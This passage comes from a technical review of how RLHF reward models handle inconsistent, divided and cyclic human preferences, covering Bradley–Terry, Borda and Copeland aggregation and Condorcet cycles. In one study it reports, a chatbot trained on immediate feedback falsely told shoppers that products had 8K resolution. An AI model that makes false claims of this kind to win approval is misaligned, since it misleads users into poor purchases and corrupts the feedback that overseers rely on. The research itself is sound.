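Raters near the top of the scale also have less room to vary. Two people could put five prompts from one theme in the same order, with a strict rater scoring them 84, 88, 92, 96 and 100 and a lenient rater scoring them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. If half of each person's ratings across the dataset look like these and the other half are 5s for harmless prompts, the strict rater's ratio is 0.02 and the lenient rater's is 0.57, although neither has contradicted themselves. Dividing by each person's overall variance doesn't remove the effect, because the strict rater's low scores for harmless prompts keep that variance high.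 The correlation of −0.65 could come largely from this effect.

The 18.6% is also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11%. The published figure is close to 28 of 150, so it may be the sum of the two counts, which come from opposite filters. Some labels would have changed whatever made the two halves differ, because their average ratings were 13 points apart and many of the prompts were borderline.

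Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way improves a reward model. They also discuss the objection that richer noise models could account for all these effects, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. They reply that different kinds of bad answer need different treatment, and that the permissive bias is not random noise.

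Their point about bias is weak, because a model that estimates how lenient each annotator is could correct for a 13-point difference. Their point about wording is stronger, because if every annotator sees only one version of the reactor request, no statistical model can infer from their answers how they would have rated the other. The noise models need data from the repeated questions that Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to ask.

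### Ratings and choices

The form of the question can also affect the answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. One group of annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7, and what was apparently a different group chose between two responses or declared a tie. The researchers then converted the scores into choices by assuming that people preferred the higher-scored response. The converted scores and the direct choices disagreed for 59.4% of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both ways, and its converted scores and direct choices disagreed for 58%.

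Only 14.2% of the human comparisons were reversals, in which A won under one format and B under the other. In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's direct choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side was a tie. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so people using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same one. Format could still have an effect if the compared labels pooled several annotators, since pooling should have raised agreement. Differences between people cannot explain GPT-3.5's inconsistency, but 49 of its 58 percentage points also involved a tie in only one format.

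Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the responses picked by the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, and those picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the model trained on ratings was ahead by less than a point. The six-point lead is only about twice its standard error, so the experiment is modest evidence that a system does better when the evaluation uses the same format as its training.

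Later studies offer related evidence, though they did not repeat the experiment. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of advice on business decisions, evaluators scored answers against a rubric and also ranked them. Their rankings correlated positively with their own scores, and more closely than different evaluators' judgements did with each other. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when they made pairwise choices than when they used a rating scale. Pairwise choices avoid differences in how people use a scale, which were large among these experts. One gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

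*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has data that would allow a better test. For the same 50 prompts, it has 25 people's ratings of each response and 25 people's choices for each pair. Researchers could compare the average results of the two formats, and averaging over that many people would largely remove the effect of individual taste.

### What annotators believe about the model

Two people can want the same outcome and still choose differently because they expect different things of the system in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) investigate this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In one of their examples, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky action leads to a situation where a good next move earns 10 points and a bad one loses 10. If the system makes the good move with probability q, the risky action is worth

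$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

and is the better choice only if q is above 0.5. An annotator who trusts the system will prefer the risky action and one who doesn't will prefer the safe one. A reward model trained on their answers would treat this as a difference in what they value.

To test whether beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The group that had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person who had seen the crashes was more cautious than a random person who had seen good driving about two times in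 three, counting ties as half.

Quality checks and balancing reduced the original 259 participants to 138, with 46 in each group. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues also used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the videos could have affected confidence as well as preference. It is unclear whether beliefs matter as much when people judge text, but an annotator could plausibly prefer a cautious medical answer because they doubt the model can handle a detailed one.

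An annotator's accurate beliefs about the agent did not always produce the best system. In one simulation, a trained agent that made random moves 30% of the time performed best when the simulated annotator knew this. With 10% random moves, the agent did better when the annotator wrongly assumed that it made none.

### Judging before the outcome is known

An annotator who has a stable preference and understands the question can still choose badly because the consequences are not yet visible. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot to find a product that met an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on feedback given right after the conversation, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

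Participants decided whether to buy the product, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
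| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

The participants' second rating fell because they had learned the outcome, while their requirements stayed the same. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Asking participants the same question twice before they knew the outcome would not have revealed the problem, since they could have given the same mistaken rating both times. The initial ratings also barely distinguished the two chatbots, so a reward that matched those ratings perfectly would have missed most of the difference in how well the chatbots served them.

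The training feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. The human study therefore shows how people fared with the finished chatbots, but it does not directly show that human feedback would have produced the same false claims.

In the hindsight method, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, and the evaluator sees that result before giving feedback. The simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so exaggerating does not earn the chatbot better feedback. In these experiments, the simulator could look up each product's features in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect, such as those that follow advice about a career or a medical treatment, will be harder to simulate.

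## What does a reward model learn from people who disagree?

Even if every annotator gave stable and well-informed answers, many would still disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one score. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, calls a procedure for combining those preferences an aggregation rule. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is one such rule, although developers usually describe it as statistical estimation. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

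Borda's rule scores a response by the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted rewards follow the order of these scores when people's judgements conflict. Halpern and colleagues trace the much older equation behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

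### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses. Assume that the developer knows the exact vote share for every pair, that every pair counts equally, and that each response can have any score at all. Let P be the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and let d be the reward margin r(y) − r(z). This pair adds the following amount to the loss:

$$-P\log\sigma(d) - (1-P)\log\sigma(-d)$$

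Raising y's score changes that amount at the rate

$$\sigma(d) - P$$

This is the share of people who should choose y according to the model, minus the share who actually do. If the prediction is too low, raising y's score reduces the loss, and if it is too high, lowering the score does. At the minimum neither helps, so the errors across all of y's opponents must cancel out:

$$\sum_{z \neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y}P(y \succ z)$$

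The right side, divided by the number of opponents, is y's Borda score. The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's average win rate. It usually can't reproduce how often a response beats each particular opponent. With ten responses, for example, it would have to match 45 pairwise vote shares using only nine independent differences in score.

Adding ½ to both sides of this equation, for a comparison of y with itself, makes the left side the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. This sum is the same increasing function of r(y) for every y, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

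The proof requires every response to be compared with the same mix of other responses. If one response has mostly been compared with weak ones, its fitted score is adjusted for this, as in chess ratings, and the ranking can differ from one based on a simple average of wins. The proof also requires the best-fitting scores to be finite. When everyone prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always reduces the loss, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. This keeps the scores finite, and the Borda ranking still holds.

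### Red, green and blue

With only two responses, the Borda order puts the majority's choice first. A third response can change the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. From first to last, two of them rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

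Red wins 7 individual comparisons, five against green and two against blue. Blue wins 6 and green wins 2. The fitted scores put red about 0.31 above blue and blue about 1.24 above green, which gives these predictions:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% actually prefer blue. Each prediction is off by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel, because red's predicted shares, 82% and 58%, add up to 140%, and so do its actual shares, 100% and 40%. More data would not help, because a million people with the same mix of tastes would produce the same scores.

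Three people in five rank blue first, so a majority prefers it to each of the other colours, which makes it the Condorcet winner. If green were not an option, blue would score 0.41 above red. Adding green puts red above blue, although nobody has changed their mind about those two colours. If the reference policy names the three colours equally often and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, the optimal policy would answer "red" about 21 times as often as "blue".

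There is a case for red winning, since nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support, though critics object that this can reward blandness. Red is the better choice if the two people who rank blue last detest it and the other three barely care, but blue is better if the three care and the two don't. The comparisons are the same in both cases because they don't record how strongly people feel.

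Green's role is harder to defend. In training, the competing responses are usually whatever a language model happened to generate, so the choice between two serious answers can depend on which weak answers appeared beside them.

Borda's rule also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extend this point to RLHF. If two of blue's three supporters falsely said they preferred green to red, red would have only 5 wins and blue would come first with 6. A contractor who sees isolated pairs can hardly plan this, but an organised group of users rating responses in a public product might.

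### Taking the majority's answer first

Developers who have several labels for a pair often reduce them to one majority label before training. In the colour example, the data would then contain three results: red beats green, blue beats red, and blue beats green. Blue wins twice, red once and green never, so blue gets the highest reward.

The derivation above shows why this works. Once every vote share has become 0 or 1, a response's Borda score is the share of contests it wins. Ranking by contests won is a voting method called Copeland's rule. Unlike Borda's rule, it always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

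A drawback of Copeland's rule is that it counts a 3–2 vote as much as a 5–0 vote. Suppose 100 people rank ten responses. Fifty-one put A first and B second, and the other 49 put B first and A last. Copeland's rule picks A, because it beats every other response by 51 to 49, even though nearly half the group likes it least. Borda's rule picks B, which everyone ranks first or second.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that developers often get Copeland's rule without intending to. To explain why RLHF works well in practice even though its loss can overrule majorities, they point out that usually only one person labels each pair, so every recorded vote share is already 0 or 1. They prove that the fitted reward then puts a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one.

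The proof is sound, but the "majority" in it is a majority of the recorded labels, and here each majority consists of one person. To see what this does to the population's preference, draw one of the five people at random for each pair of colours and record that person's choice. Red always beats green. The other two results vary:

- Blue beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, so it comes first 36% of the time.
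- Red beats blue, and therefore both rivals, 40% of the time.
- In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so all three get the same score.

Blue, the colour most people prefer, comes first less often than red. In each of these cases the reward is consistent with the labels, as the theorem requires. Blue does better if one randomly drawn person judges all three pairs, as each InstructGPT contractor did when ranking a set of responses. Blue then comes first 60% of the time, but the reward only reproduces that one person's ranking.

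A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose that the same three kinds of answer compete on thousands of similar prompts, with one label for each pair. No single pair shows a split vote, but blue-type answers beat red-type answers in about 60% of the labels. Because a random person's label matches the vote share on average, the loss pulls the scores back towards the Borda ranking. Collecting one label per pair therefore preserves majority preferences only if the model scores each prompt separately, but a reward model is trained to generalize across prompts.

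Xiao and colleagues call this agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and recommend taking an explicit majority vote when several labels are available. With few annotators, that vote is unreliable on close questions. If 60% of the population prefers blue, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer blue 65% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 68% of the time. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that many comparisons have a clearly better answer, on which Borda, Copeland and most individual annotators would agree.

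### What trained reward models do on divided pairs

After studying the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on these datasets could distinguish pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. For each dataset, they trained two reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one on the majority label for each pair and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example.

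The researchers then took about 500 unseen pairs from each dataset and used each model's scores to calculate the probability that a person would prefer the response the model scored higher. This probability is always at least 0.5, and it measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

| Unseen pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
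|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators were divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was as confident on the 178 divided pairs as on the 127 agreed ones. Its confidence on the divided pairs was defensible, because each pair had four annotators and 0.75 would be a sensible estimate for a 3–1 split. But it should have been more confident on the pairs where annotators agreed.

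Training on all the labels lowered the model's confidence on agreed and divided pairs alike. Its confidence of 0.66 on divided pairs is plausible, but 0.67 is too low for agreed ones, so the model had not learned which pairs divide people. In HelpSteer2, the models were more confident on agreed pairs than on divided ones, as they should be, but only by 0.03 with majority labels and 0.04 with all labels. They did somewhat better at recognising ties.

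The Bradley–Terry formula can represent any vote share for a single pair with a suitable margin between the two rewards, so it is not the main obstacle. The model has to predict that share from the text, which is difficult because features such as length may attract some readers as strongly as they put off others. Zhang and colleagues also tried reward models that output a range of scores for each response, to capture how much people's views of it vary.

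### When the data leave out the reason

Two annotators can read the same prompt and responses and choose differently because of something missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context. It could be the annotator's identity, income or mood, or the goal in their instructions.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to American colleges. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. If these users make up 80% of the total, the vote share for mentioning the grant is 0.2 and its margin is −1.39. Because the reward model isn't given users' incomes, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out for everyone, however much the other 20% would benefit from the information.

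Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward still ranks responses by their average value to people if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to people's opinions of every response. That condition is reasonable for momentary lapses of attention, but it fails for the Pell Grant, which one group needs and the other merely finds irrelevant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden goal using comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. In about half of these, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the rest they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which goal applied to each comparison. The researchers trained one model on each half and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful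 answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Matched people's choices on helpfulness | Variation explained by the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25% | 68% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from separate models that output a range of scores. It estimates the share of variation in people's valuations explained by the prompt and response, with hidden factors accounting for the rest. Combining the two goals lowered this share to 0.53. A second version of the method gave lower values throughout (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the exact figures mean little, but the share fell in both versions.

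Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing the two goals is one cause of successful jailbreaks. The result supports this, though any training on helpfulness might have raised the model's score for a detailed harmful answer. A model given the goal behind each label would provide a cleaner comparison, because it could learn from the same data without mixing the goals. Developers can record a goal more easily when they set it themselves than when annotators privately interpret the same instruction in different ways.

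### When near-duplicates shift the scores

Borda's rule compares each response with the others in the data, so the scores depend on how many versions of each answer the data contain. Suppose the colour survey includes three more shades of red, and people have no consistent preference among the four reds. Each red now beats green 5–0, loses to blue 2–3 and wins half its votes against the other reds, for a total of 14.5 votes. Blue beats green and all four reds 3–2, for a total of 15. Blue moves into first place because the survey includes more reds. Adding shades of green instead would extend red's lead.

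Language models readily produce this kind of repetition because they can phrase one answer in many ways. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that under the standard fit, adding a response almost identical to an existing one can change the scores by more than a negligible amount.

The researchers illustrated this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-duplicates and trained it again, descriptions of art scored highest on average.

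Their solution is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of that space nearer to it than to any other response. In one example, a point in the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. When a near-duplicate appears beside it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, so the pair has only slightly more influence than the single point. With these weights, the average scores for food, art and romance barely changed when the duplicates appeared.

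The experiment used simulated people and a prompt designed to produce sharply different kinds of answer, and Procaccia and colleagues say that it does not show how common the problem is in practice. Their guarantee also depends on the measure of similarity. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a developer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close. A poor measure could treat two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" as close, though annotators would not consider them interchangeable.

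### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

With unrestricted scores, the reward never reverses a unanimous preference if each person ranks the responses consistently. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A must have the higher Borda score. But real reward models calculate every score from the same features of the text, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this restriction can lead a model to score B above A even when everyone prefers A.

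A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with a single annotator. Suppose the features are detail and accuracy, and the annotator values accuracy twice as much as detail. Response A scores 1 on detail and 0 on accuracy, B scores 0 on both, and C scores −0.1 on detail and 0.1 on accuracy. The annotator therefore ranks A first, C second and B third.

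Now suppose the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, which limits their overall size. The annotator's own priorities would give the weights in the first row below, and minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives those in the second.

| Weights on detail and accuracy | A's margin over B | A's margin over C | C's margin over B | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.45 and 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
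| 1.00 and 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 1.34 |

The first set of weights ranks all three responses correctly but has the higher loss. The loss falls as correct margins grow, so it is lower when nearly all the weight is on detail, which clearly separates A from the other two. This misranks B and C, but the error is small because the two are so alike that their margin is tiny either way. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limited weights to a budget that goes mostly to the comparisons with the largest effect on the loss.

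The limit on the weights is artificial with one annotator, but disagreement between annotators creates a similar one. When people vote both ways on a pair, a large reward margin in either direction increases the loss, which keeps the weights small. Using six responses and two groups of annotators with opposing tastes, Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model fitted to such votes can contradict a preference that both groups share.

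Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with two more flexible kinds of reward, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. But more flexible rewards need larger counterexamples. A polynomial of degree 2 needs 8 responses in carefully chosen positions, and one of degree 10 needs 112. The proofs give no estimate of how often unanimity fails.

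Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to systems that replace voters with a few written principles. Agreement among three principles is common, and a reward could then rank a response below one that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Ge and colleagues first tried majority labels. With a linear reward, these recover the majority's ranking of all the responses whenever such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it, but they can still violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a new rule, which fills the ranking from the top. At each place it chooses the response with the most majority wins, as long as some linear reward can produce that order without reversing a unanimous preference.
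- *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds a separate adjustment to each response's linear score. Solving a set of linear constraints then gives rewards that respect both unanimity and the majority's ranking. The guarantee covers the responses in the data, while the purpose of a reward model is to score new ones.
- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. If the comparisons cover every possible direction of difference between features evenly, and all have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimity. It can still overrule a majority.

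A developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Covering every direction evenly is much harder when responses have thousands of features, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths still vary.

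## Can a group's preferences run in a circle, and do they?

In the colour survey, the majority preferences formed a ranking of blue, then red, then green. The fitted scores put red first, but other scores would have matched that ranking. Sometimes no scores can match the majority preferences, because those preferences run in a circle.

### Three groups and three responses

Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the 1780s. Pooling the votes creates the cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

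For the Bradley–Terry model to predict a vote share of two thirds, the reward margin must equal the log-odds, log(⅔ ÷ ⅓) = log 2, or about 0.69. Matching all three votes would therefore require margins that add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But whatever the scores are,

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0$$

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, calls the total of the three log-odds the cycle sum. Scores can reproduce all three vote shares only if it is zero.

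The best fit gives all three responses the same score, since each wins half its comparisons on average. The model then predicts an even split on every pair. Its loss is 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), while a model that predicted the true vote shares would have a loss of 0.637. The cycle therefore adds about 0.057 nats per comparison to the loss. A reward model would also learn equal scores if annotators had no preference among the three responses, so equal scores could mean either indifference or a circle of clear majorities.

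When the groups differ in size, the fitted reward does rank the responses, and it overrules at least one majority. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, illustrates voting rules with groups of 30%, 45% and 25%, who rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. He does not present this as a cycle, but it is one:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
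|---|---:|---:|
| A or B | 55% | 38% |
| B or C | 75% | 58% |
| C or A | 70% | 53% |

B gets the highest score and A the lowest, although 55% of people prefer A to B. If the reference policy produces the three equally often and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B more than 100 times as often as A.

The cycle sum can also differ from zero when there is no cycle. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two vote shares imply that 69% should prefer A to C, so no scores fit all three shares exactly. Scores can still put A, B and C in the order the majorities prefer, which is impossible when the majorities form a cycle.

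### When a reward can represent majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no vote is tied, a reward can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They require only that the response the majority prefers gets the higher score, so the result applies to every way of turning scores into choices, including the Bradley–Terry model.

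Scores cannot match preferences that contain a cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If there is no cycle and the number of responses is finite, we can always find scores that match. We start from any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Since we can never return to an earlier response, we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

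Checking responses three at a time is enough to tell whether a group's preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

A cycle also doesn't always affect which response is best. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. No reward can match all of these majority preferences, but a reward could still rank the fourth response first.

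### How likely are cycles?

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one cycle}) \;\geq\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants whose values the proof leaves open.

The probability of a cycle depends on how annotators come by their rankings. In the simplest model, each annotator independently draws one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. With three responses and three annotators, 12 of the 6³ = 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. As the number of annotators grows, the figure rises only to about 8.8%. If every mix of the six rankings is equally likely instead, about 6% of mixes produce a cycle, according to the researchers' simulation. Adding responses, rather than annotators, therefore drives the probability towards 1. Dong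 and colleagues wrongly cite the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

The more general version, called the Luce model, lets some responses be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until every response is ranked. The theorem still holds if all the weights stay within fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

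Under this model, the share of the whole population that prefers response i to response j is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}=\sigma(\log\lambda_i-\log\lambda_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the reward. A scalar reward can therefore represent the population's preferences exactly, and the cycles in the theorem come from asking a small number of people. For example, if A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, 67% of the population prefers A to B, 67% prefers B to C and 80% prefers A to C. A panel of three people drawn from this population produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of a hundred almost never does.

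The cycles are real if those few annotators are the people whose preferences matter, but they are not evidence that the public's preferences run in a circle. The whole population has a cycle only if large groups rank the responses in systematically different ways, as in the three-thirds example, and the Luce model has no such groups.

Real preferences may also cycle less because they are correlated. Many responses are plainly better than others, and when annotators agree that one group of responses is better than another, no cycle can include responses from both groups. Some kinds of disagreement don't produce cycles either. If responses differ only in length and each person prefers those closer to their own ideal length, then the response that suits the person with the median ideal beats every other, however varied the ideals are. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. This result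 is no longer guaranteed when people also disagree about a second quality, such as tone, so correlation makes cycles less likely but still possible.

The probability of "at least one cycle" can also be high when cycles are rare. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so if only 1% of those groups cycled, there would be 1.2 cycles on average. Many would involve nearly equal responses, where a wrong order does little harm. A cycle of 51% majorities adds about 0.0002 nats per comparison to the reward model's loss, nearly 300 times less than a cycle of two-thirds majorities.

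### Why a richer representation can expose a cycle

A reward model scores its internal representation of a response, so it must give the same score to any two responses with identical representations. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a model that knows every vote share, into two parts. The first comes from information that the representation discards. The second comes from conflict that remains in the votes when responses are distinguished only by their representations, and that the scores do not resolve.

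Their example uses two features to describe the responses in the cycle formed by three equal groups of people. Suppose A contains a worked example, B cites a source, and C does both. A representation that records only worked examples can't distinguish A from C. Two thirds of people prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, so averaging these votes makes B appear tied with both and hides the cycle. Also recording whether a response cites a source separates A from C and reveals the cycle.

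| What the representation records | Loss from discarded information | Loss from unresolved conflict | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worked examples only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Worked examples and sources | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The loss has moved from one column to the other, and the total hasn't changed. More generally, if a richer representation keeps everything in the coarser one, a reward model using it can produce the same scores as the coarser model. So the conflict term may increase, but the lowest achievable total on the same votes can't.

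In experiments, Dong and colleagues found that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They used simulated preferences and three real datasets: Jester, in which people rate jokes; Sushi, in which they rank types of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which they compare chatbots' responses in conversations of several turns. For the real datasets, they represented each item with a standard sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. As they added dimensions, the loss from discarded information fell and the loss from conflict rose on all three datasets.

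The theory predicts that the two parts move in opposite directions. But when the representations are nested and the scores are fitted perfectly, this movement can't make the total rise again, so a rise must have another cause, such as incomplete fitting. The paper's results for DPO differ because the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, instead of refitting them.

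These experiments also don't establish how often people's preferences cycle. Some of the conflict could come from vote shares like the three 60% majorities above, which form a ranking but don't fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores.

Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of fitting a reward and then shifting the responses towards those it scored highly. The total excess loss grew, while the conflict term rose in some settings and fell in others. They prove that training the representation and reward together does not inherently tend to find the best balance between the two parts.

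### Looking for cycles in human judgements

Researchers have counted cycles since Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a test of judges' consistency in 1940. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula. If n responses each meet every other once and response i wins sᵢ times, the number of groups of three that cycle is

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}$$

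The first term counts all groups of three responses. The second counts the groups without a cycle, in which exactly one response beats the other two. If four responses win 3, 1, 1 and 1 times, T is 4 − 3 = 1. The one cycle is among the three responses that lose to the clear winner.

A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three. Someone with a definite ranking who picked the higher-ranked option in each pair 80% of the time, about as consistently as the participants in the three-day retest, would still produce one by mistake in 16% of groups. A measured rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence of circular preferences without repeated answers or enough votes to rule out chance.

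Few preference datasets can reveal a cycle among human judgements of model responses, because that requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several people's votes on every pair. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, but a single person's ranking can't contain a cycle.

A larger dataset doesn't by itself help detect circular preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of its main sources is a set of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Because each comment has a single score, preferences derived this way can't run in a circle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

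Published evidence of cycles in human preferences is scarce. One example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of these comparisons between 20 models and found some cycles. In one, visitors favoured gpt4all-13b-snoozy over RWKV-4-Raven-14B, RWKV over chatglm-6b, and chatglm over gpt4all.
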